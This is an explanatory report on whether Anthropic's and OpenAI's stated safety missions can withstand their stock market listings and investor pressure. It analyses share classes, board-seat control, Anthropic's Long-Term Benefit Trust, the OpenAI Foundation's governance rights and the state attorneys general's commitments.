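# Would AI labs' safety missions survive a stock market listing and investor pressure?

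## The two companies, their missions and the money they need

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are artificial intelligence companies based in San Francisco. Both want to build far more capable systems than they sell today. Each company's legal documents also state a public purpose, roughly that advanced AI should turn out well for humanity, and each has a body outside ordinary shareholder control to protect that purpose.

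Building these systems costs hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it from investors, who normally expect directors to run a company for their benefit. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and OpenAI expects to follow in 2027, so both will answer to far more owners. Lawyers, investors and writers on AI disagree about whether the safety purpose will still have much influence on the companies' decisions when it costs those owners money.

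### What each company promises

Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The phrase appears in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document of a Delaware company, and on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. The cover also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, which Anthropic created to help ensure that it balances its goals responsibly. The trust elects a majority of the board. A promise to balance goals is weaker than a promise to put safety first, because a director can keep it and still choose profit in any particular case.

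OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation shares that mission and appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. When it was still planning this structure, OpenAI promised that the company's charter would make the mission guide safety decisions. On paper, that promise goes further than Anthropic's wording.

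OpenAI's leaders mostly deny that making money in general conflicts with the mission. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of the board in *Built to benefit everyone*, said that the mission and commercial success "advance together" because the more the business earns, the more the foundation's shares are worth and the more it can spend on causes such as curing diseases. That argument holds for philanthropy, but it does not cover cases where the profitable decision is also the dangerous one. The shares also give the foundation a financial interest in the company it oversees, whereas Anthropic designed its trust to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

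### How they got here

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to pay for larger-scale research. The subsidiary was "capped-profit", meaning that it limited what investors could earn. On October 28, 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. Investors can now earn unlimited returns, which opened the way to a listing, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. When the deal closed, the nonprofit foundation owned 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%.

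The last obstacle was a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder, to undo the conversion. A judge dismissed it in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late. On June 8 OpenAI announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft for a listing. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the company had not settled on a date because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

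Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so it never had to convert. It added the trust in 2023. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. It submitted a confidential draft filing on June 1, a week before OpenAI announced one. It published the full filing on October 26 and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19.

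OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing work on safety and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026). In early November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). In the latest report, on December 1, EconoTimes said the company expects to list in the first half of that year (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

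### Shares, boards and listings

A share is part ownership of a company. It usually gives its owner a vote on certain decisions and a right to part of any profit the company pays out, as well as part of the price if someone buys the whole business. But a share can carry voting rights without any right to money. Anthropic's trust owns a single share of this kind, which lets it vote on directors.

Shareholders elect a company's directors rather than running the company themselves. The directors form the board, which hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as a merger. Executives do the rest. Whoever can elect and remove directors therefore has great power over a company, but that power is hard to use to control particular decisions. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quoted the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis as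 saying that Anthropic's trust cannot make everyday decisions for the directors it elects, and has to go to the effort of removing them if it dislikes what they do.

A company can issue several kinds of shares with different rights, called share classes. Founders of technology companies often use them to keep control after selling most of the stock. Anthropic has five classes, including one founders' share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. All owners of OpenAI Group have the same type of stock, but the foundation controls the board through rights that no other owner has.

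A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected and a stated public benefit. Gadinis illustrated the difference with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered far more than the company's advisers thought it was worth, so in Gadinis's view even directors who distrusted him would have breached their duties by refusing. Directors of a PBC could also have weighed the effect on the public. Few listed companies are PBCs, and all are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems. Some investors may pay less for a PBC's shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

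A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company files disclosures with the SEC, sets a price with its banks and sells the shares, which then trade on a stock exchange. After that, it must publish its finances regularly, and anyone can see its market value. The company receives money only from shares it sells itself, not from later trades between investors, but a high share price makes it cheaper to raise more money and to pay staff in stock.

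An activist shareholder is an investor who buys shares in order to change a company's policy or its board. A typical campaign begins with a stake of a few percent and a private letter to the directors. If they resist, the activist publicizes its demands and may nominate rival candidates at the next board election. Activists with small stakes can win these elections because other shareholders, especially large funds, vote with them. A listed company cannot turn away an unwanted buyer of its shares, as a private company usually can.

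### The money

Anthropic's offering closed on November 20, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares, which carry one vote each, at $83 a share, for about $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares and kept the proceeds, so roughly $91.6 billion went to the company. Seven businesses (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) also bought 313 million non-voting shares at the same price in a private sale worth about $26.0 billion. Anthropic therefore raised about $117.6 billion before fees. These businesses make or rent out the hardware that AI runs on, so any influence they have over Anthropic comes from supply contracts rather than votes.

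Even this sum is small beside what Anthropic has agreed to spend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, put the company's money on hand before the listing at $131 billion and its commitments to pay for computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. The money on hand and the proceeds of the listing add up to about $249 billion, a little under a third of the commitments. Customers or new investors will have to supply the rest. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, covering the rest would take about eight years of revenue, even if Anthropic had no other expenses.

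That comparison overstates the strain, because revenue grew 45% in those three months and the company's cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. Still, the plan depends on continued growth, and holding back a strong model for safety reasons would slow that growth.

OpenAI looks more exposed, though outsiders know less about its finances. Investors committed $122 billion to it in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. But Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026) reported that by the end of October it had lowered the target to about $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after some investors cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI stocks. OpenAI had secured about $11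 billion by early November, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), and the round was still open on December 1.

OpenAI can raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but the episode shows how quickly investors can change their minds. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told O'Brien in June that OpenAI did not have many other places to look for the capital it needs. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, made a similar case for a listing, saying that public markets are much bigger than private ones.

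### When a mission binds

A company may act safely for reasons unrelated to its legal structure, such as customers' dislike of unreliable products, the threat of being punished in court for negligence, or a chief executive who cares about safety. Safe behavior alone therefore doesn't show that the structure has any effect. In this report, a mission binds a company when the company gives up significant money for its stated safety purpose and would not have done so without its governance structure.

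OpenAI's postponed listing shows how hard it is to establish the second half. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quoted Altman calling September an "ill-advised moment to go public". Suppose that safety work was the reason, and that waiting cost OpenAI money, which is plausible given how its private round then went. The delay would still count as binding only if it would not have happened without the foundation or its power over the board. If Altman postponed the listing by choice, the delay is evidence about him, not about the foundation's influence.

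Investor pressure can take three forms. The first follows a listing, which gives managers a share price to defend and employees whose savings depend on it. The second is a funding shortage, which can affect a private company as badly as a listed one. A company that cannot pay its computing bills may have to accept investors' terms or release a product it would rather hold back. The third is deliberate pressure from activists, who use votes and publicity, or from a hostile bidder, who tries to buy the company. These pressures need different defences, because the right share classes can defeat an activist but cannot oblige anyone to invest in a company that is short of money.

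People hold roughly four views on how this will end, and some hold more than one. The companies say their governance structures protect their missions. Taylor called OpenAI's arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry", and at both companies ordinary investors cannot vote on the directors whom the mission body chooses.

Sceptics expect the structure to fail when enough money is at stake. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly", though she did not predict failure. She also asked whether the two companies would rethink their models' guardrails as Chinese competitors offer models that answer almost anything.

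Others think the founders' character matters more than the company's structure, and Mowshowitz gives the main reason to think so in Anthropic's case. In his reading of the filing, the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust. Investors would then have little say, but the trust might also have little in a serious dispute, and the outcome would depend on whether the seven founders mean what they say. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens one motive for putting profit first but doesn't reduce ambition or the fear of falling behind a rival.

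The remaining camp thinks that only outside regulation can bind AI labs. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, calls for a second kind of prospectus that would set out the risks to everyone other than investors. Disclosure is a mild form of regulation, but Anthropic's own plans offer some support for going further. According to Mowshowitz, the company does not intend to slow frontier AI by itself and thinks the whole industry would have to do it together. Anthropic's trust cannot arrange that, because it elects directors at only one company.

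## Counting the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's trustees act mainly through the company's board, so their power depends on how many of its seven directors they choose. They can fill three seats by themselves. They are usually credited with a fourth, which would give them a majority, but that choice needs the approval of a board committee or, if the committee refuses, of the company's employees. The founders choose the remaining three directors. One director whom neither side can choose alone could therefore settle a serious dispute between the founders and the trustees.

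### The five classes of shares

Of Anthropic's five classes of common stock, only Class A trades on Nasdaq.

| Class | Holders | What they can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, at one vote a share, with 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
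| T (one share) | The trust | The election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include shareholders' proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trustees do not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Class F keeps 50.1% of the vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. If a business partner sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares, which carry votes, but this only divides the remaining 49.9% among more shares.

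Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power when The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* revealed the plan for a founders' majority in August 2026. The stated aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. By Lichtenberg's figures, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's structure is unusual because a second body elects most of the board.

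In practice the founders' margin is wider than 50.1 to 49.9, because they also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Other figures in Lichtenberg's article allow a rough estimate of their total share of the vote. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its own charitable fund, which implies about 17 billion shares before the offering and about 18 billion after it. Around a third of those are Class N, so about 12 billion can vote on general matters. The seven founders own about 1.7 billion of these, or 14%, which adds 7 percentage points to their 50.1% and brings them to about 57%. By the same estimate, the shares that investors bought in the offering for $93.5 billion carry about 5% of the vote.

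The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes shares that belong to charities. He does so under two irrevocable proxies, which Rijo (2026) found among the contracts attached to the filing and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

### The seven board seats

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes how the company filled its board seats under the charter in force in early October. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus, is the best account of the period after the listing.

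| Seats | Who chose before the listing | Who chooses now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | The general vote, in which the founders have a majority |
| 1 | Investors with voting preferred shares | The same general vote |
| 3 | The trust | The trust |
| 1 | The trust | The trust, subject to extra approval |

The extra approval works like a limited veto. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the trust's four directors is the "designated" director. When the trustees nominate someone for that seat, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote. It can do the same if the trustees try to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct. Employees appear to cast these votes with Class E stock, which they lose if they go to work for a competitor.

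Outside investors lost the most in this change. Anthropic created a board seat for them in 2023 so that the board would hear their views, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital held it before the listing. The founders can now fill that seat as they like.

The trustees lost a little power, because they can now fill only three seats outright. Nothing in the old charter stopped them from filling four, although loops suspected that an unpublished voting agreement might limit whom they could pick. But the trustees are stronger than before relative to investors, who can no longer elect anyone without the founders' help.

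How much the veto matters depends on who controls the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. A Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) said the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee. The report named no other members, so the founders' control of the committee is plausible but not established. A board ordinarily appoints its own committees, so four directors loyal to the trust could change the membership unless Anthropic's charter fixes it.

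Oddly, the trust's status as controlling shareholder allows a founder to sit on the committee that can resist the trust. But Anthropic gave other oversight posts to directors the trustees elected. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director.

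To have a majority in practice, the trustees must also fill their seats. The software executive Jay Kreps resigned from the board in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by late October. That left three directors the trustees had chosen and three others. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trustees' directors could not outvote the rest of the board, though the trustees could have changed this by filling the vacant seat.

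### How the founders cast their vote

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders own. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann, usually counted as a co-founder too, is not a member. Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

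A majority of the founders in the LLC decides how to vote the share. While all seven remain, four people can direct 50.1% of the general vote. If they cannot form a majority, the LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose that three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A shareholders vote 70% to 30% against. The Class F votes then also split 70% to 30% against, and the proposal fails by that margin. When the founders are split, ordinary shareholders therefore decide the outcome, including the outside investors Class F is supposed to protect the company from.

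The founders' giving pledges do not weaken their control, because they keep their say even if they give away nearly all their shares. When founders leave, control is concentrated among those who remain. With three founders left in the LLC, two of them could direct a majority of the general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Class F ends only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

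The Class A shareholders would elect the three directors whom the trustees do not choose. To slow any attempt to take over the board, Anthropic would also divide it into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so only two or three of the seven directors would come up for election in a given year. Most large American companies have replaced staggered boards with annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders.

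Class T has no end date, so after Class F ends, the trust would have more power over the board than any other party. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. Outside shareholders could win all three remaining seats and still lack a majority, provided the trustees had kept their own four filled with people they trusted. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the share, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

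### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a search of about a year. Since then, the trustees have chosen their fellow trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

Management's formal role in these appointments may have shrunk. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the documents as Anthropic's outside lawyers, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees had to consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments and consider their views. Zinner, describing the rules in the final prospectus, mentions only advance notice to the nominating committee. If the duty to consult has gone, the trustees are freer to appoint someone the founders dislike.

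The trustees have not used their freedom to build a body of AI safety experts. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation. Both had left by spring 2024, Christiano to work at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is the only one of the original five who remains.

Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organization. The other trustees at the time of the listing were former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. One seat was vacant. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported his appointment in October. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national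 security. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models, had been a trustee but was no longer on the trust.

Anthropic's filing still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, though none of the four made a career in it. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, which seems right. Bernanke and Fontaine may be very good at noticing when executives are hiding something or when a director has become too loyal to them. But deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release takes technical judgment, and for that the trustees will have to rely on other people, many of whom work for Anthropic.

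Their access to information therefore matters. Under the arrangement Morley and colleagues described, trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also give the trustees advance notice of certain major actions, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The 2024 charter gave the trustees five calendar days to respond to such a share transfer.

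Some accounts credit the trustees with more power than this. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, the trust can stop company decisions. But Anthropic denied in its filing that trustees have authority over daily management or strategy. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that trustees can ask their directors to stop something, and can replace directors who ignore them. That takes effort, as Gadinis pointed out, and five days is not long to find a new director.

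### How to change or override the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment when it announced it. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trustees gained board seats. Anthropic expected the trustees and either the board or the shareholders to agree on most changes.

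The size of the majority became public in 2024, after the AI governance critic Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) gave shareholders two ways to meet the threshold. They needed either 85% of all the shares entitled to vote generally, excluding the trust's own, or combined approval from a set portion of the founders' voting shares, half of the earliest investors' preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. Changing the trust's provisions in the charter also required at least 75% of the board, which gives the trustees strong protection once they choose most directors.

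By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent and large majorities of several share classes. loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Anthropic has since published the trust agreement, so a complaint that critics had made for more than two years no longer holds. Rijo lists it among the exhibits to the October 26 filing, along with the founders' agreement, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. The voting agreement that worried loops is not listed under that name, though private companies' voting agreements normally lapse at a listing. The list also doesn't mention a separate agreement on the trustees' access to information. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts,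 such as the prices it pays for chips.

The 2024 thresholds cannot have carried over unchanged, because preferred shares normally turn into common stock when a company lists. Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, but his one-line takeaway doesn't specify how. He could mean the procedure for the designated director, in which the nominating committee refuses and employees have the final vote, or a power to amend the trust itself. The first would let founders and employees deny the trustees a dependable majority, while the second could end the trust's role. The amendment clause of the published agreement is the first place to check how durable the trust is.

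### Three disputes, with the votes counted

Suppose every Class A shareholder except the founders supports a resolution urging Anthropic to release its strongest models sooner. They have about 43% of the vote and the founders about 57%, so the resolution fails. Even if the founders had already given away all their Class A shares, it would fail by 50.1% to 49.9%. Investors would need the founders to split in the LLC without a majority. Class F would then follow the Class A votes, of which outsiders hold about 86%, and the resolution would pass easily. But such resolutions usually only advise the board. Even in an election of directors, the same margin would give investors at most three of the seven seats.

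If the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, they would have to act through the board. On a full board, the four directors they chose could outvote the two Amodeis and Razavi by 4 to 3. If the designated director sided with Amodei, the motion would lose by 3 to 4. The trustees could then try to replace that director, but without an accusation of misconduct they would have to persuade either a committee that includes Amodei's sister or the employees Amodei leads. If Amodei stayed out of the meeting because of his conflict of interest, the vote would be 4 to 2 with the designated director's support and 3 to 3 without it, and a tie would defeat the motion. On the six-member board of October 2026, the vote without him would have been 3 to 2 for removal.

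Class F would give Amodei little direct help in such a fight, since founders cannot use it to remove the trust's directors. Employees would matter more. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalled that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and that he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Unlike OpenAI's employees at the time, Anthropic's have a formal vote on directors when the trustees and the nominating committee disagree.

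The third dispute is an attempt by the founders to weaken the trust. Changing the charter through the board would be hard. If the 75% rule of 2024 still applies, the founders need six of the seven directors, so they would have to add three whom the trustees elected to their own three. Among shareholders, they would start with 50.1% of the votes, well short of the old 85% threshold. The missing 34.9 percentage points are about 70% of the Class A votes. The founders' own shares would supply part of that, and they would have to win over about 65% of the other Class A shares. That is difficult but conceivable, because investors might gladly help remove a body that can put safety ahead of their returns.

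The 85% test would also work differently now. In 2023 Morley and colleagues defended the failsafe as a protection for shareholders against the trustees. Since the listing, the outside shareholders together could not reach even half the votes without the founders. If Anthropic kept a threshold of this kind and counts Class F toward it, the founders can veto any use of the failsafe. Investors then could no longer abolish the trust over the founders' objections, but they also could not use the failsafe to rein in trustees who had grown too close to the founders.

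The founders could also act more quietly, by leaving the trust's rules alone and preventing it from having four directors it can depend on. This would require a majority of the nominating committee, and employee support each time the trustees proposed an independent-minded candidate for the designated seat. The trustees would still hold three seats, so they could block anything that needed 75% of the board, but they could not force the company to hold back a model.

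### Is the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman made the best-known case against the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety ahead of profit, but shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not published the details. Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked, and also objected that the two trustees who knew most about AI safety had left and not been replaced.

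Stein-Perlman viewed Anthropic slightly more favorably after reading the charter. The 75% board rule looked like strong protection, and the charter contained no obvious trick. Stein-Perlman still worried about a provision that lets the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders enforce the trust agreement. Someone told Stein-Perlman that this was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke their own rules, which is reassuring if correct.

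The trust's designers reply that ordinarily only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have every reason to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic argued in 2023 that AI could do enormous good or harm to people who have no contract with the company and so no way to bargain with it. The trust makes most directors answerable to trustees who are supposed to take those people into account. It leaves ordinary commercial decisions alone, but in Anthropic's example it can make sure that executives have reason to assess new models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of caring above all about being first to market.

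Morley and colleagues added that a body this new needed some way to correct mistakes. That is a fair reason to have a failsafe, since a trust that nobody could amend would be dangerous. The trustees choose their own successors and might choose badly for decades. But it does not show that Anthropic set the threshold in the right place or gave the override to the right people, and Morley and colleagues were not neutral judges of their own design.

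Calling the trust powerless is too strong now, though it was a reasonable suspicion in 2024. The trustees can install and remove three directors without anyone's permission and can nominate a fourth. Anthropic has also published the agreement that Stein-Perlman wanted to see. Investors are now much less likely to overrule the trust, because they would need the founders' help to do it.

Founders and employees are now the groups best placed to overrule the trust. Anthropic's filing called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they may well be. But the failure Anthropic itself gave as an example in 2023 was executives caring too much about reaching the market first. The trustees can be sure of only three of the board's seven votes to prevent that.

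## Counting the votes at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, so no seat is in dispute. It would keep that power even if it sold every share that gives it a claim on profits. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors also appear to sit on the company's board, which weakens its oversight because most of the people who are supposed to overrule the company also share responsibility for its commercial success.

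### Who owns OpenAI

The foundation's 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft's roughly 27% date from the restructuring of October 2025. The company issued new shares in later funding rounds, which reduced both percentages. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* that Amazon would invest $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Other investors brought the round to $122 billion, which raised the valuation to $852 billion.

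The new shares come to about 14% of the enlarged company. If the foundation and Microsoft bought none of them, the foundation's stake fell to about 22% and Microsoft's to about 23%. The round that was still open in December would further reduce the foundation's stake by less than half a percentage point. A table of OpenAI's shareholders that circulated online in April listed the foundation's stake as 25.8%, which is hard to reconcile with a round of that size unless the foundation received extra shares. According to the news site Parameter, the table appears to combine public filings with private share sales, so it may not be the company's own record.

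### The share that controls the board

This dilution doesn't affect who appoints the board. The foundation does that through Class N, a separate class of stock that carries governance rights and that only the foundation holds. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but it carries almost no votes.) Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the foundation could sell its whole economic stake at any time and still control the board.

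The terms appear in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) the day before the restructuring closed. For as long as the foundation holds Class N, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The memorandum also gives it the power to remove them, but without the word "sole". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the conversion, cites a clause in the company's charter that also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the foundation can remove at most a third of the board this way in any twelve months.

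Such a vote would be hard to win. If every ordinary share counts equally and the foundation owns 22%, investors would need about 85% of the other shares to reach two-thirds. If nobody has left since July 2026, the board has nine members, so investors could remove three in a year and would need a little over a year to remove a majority. The foundation would then choose the replacements, so investors who removed a director for being too cautious could not pick a bolder one.

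### What the attorneys general required

Delaware and California had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit as a large shareholder without control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) says OpenAI wanted to restructure partly because SoftBank made new funding conditional on ending the profit cap, and that the company dropped its first plan after talks with the attorneys general. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, called that plan a "flagrant misappropriation" in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. The attorneys general obtained about 20 commitments in return for not objecting to the second plan.

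The most important one suspends a PBC's usual balancing of interests. On safety and security issues, the mission is the only thing that OpenAI's directors may weigh, and the California Attorney General's memorandum expressly rules out "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Suppose that holding back a new model for three months would make it safer but cost $5 billion in sales. An ordinary PBC director could decide that the delay was not worth the money, whereas an OpenAI director would have to leave the $5 billion out of the decision. (A director could still argue that the mission itself needs the revenue, and that argument would be hard to disprove.)

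OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon surely qualifies. It is less clear whether the rule covers the budget for safety research or the terms of a military contract. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. OpenAI will usually be the first to decide what the rule covers, so it could greatly weaken the rule, with little public notice, by reading it narrowly.

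Under the second major commitment, the Safety and Security Committee must remain a committee of the foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority is public. The memorandum is also ambiguous about how permanent this authority is. It provides that the committee will keep the power to halt releases, but it requires only advance notice to the attorney general of material changes to the committee's authority.

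Several other terms protect the foundation's control. The company needs the foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- merge or sell major assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create new shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N

The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These clauses give officials time to object or go to court, but do not require their approval for a change.

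A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets that test. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide this training together.

### The deadlines of October 2026

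OpenAI had one year from the restructuring to find a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. The first was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put each of them on both boards.

In September, weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is a full director of the foundation and only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) instead reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, which would not have met the condition.

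That satisfies Delaware, which asked for at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board. California instead called for "at least one current NFP director", in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum. OpenAI had described the plan as a second director who would "transition" off the company's board. A strict reader could say that this has not happened. But the condition was meant to secure a second director without duties to the company, and a newcomer serves that purpose better than someone who had spent a year on both boards. Christiano is also a new director with relevant expertise, which critics had asked for.

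The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The memorandum sets no date for the first report, but the first year after the restructuring ended in late October. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed all the commitments at the start of September and found that OpenAI had not published a report. It was not yet late, so the review cannot show whether OpenAI published it on time.

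### Who decides on a release

The committee is the last check on a release, after two stages inside the company. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses what a model could do and recommends safeguards. Then Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explained in November 2026. The committee can then overrule that decision.

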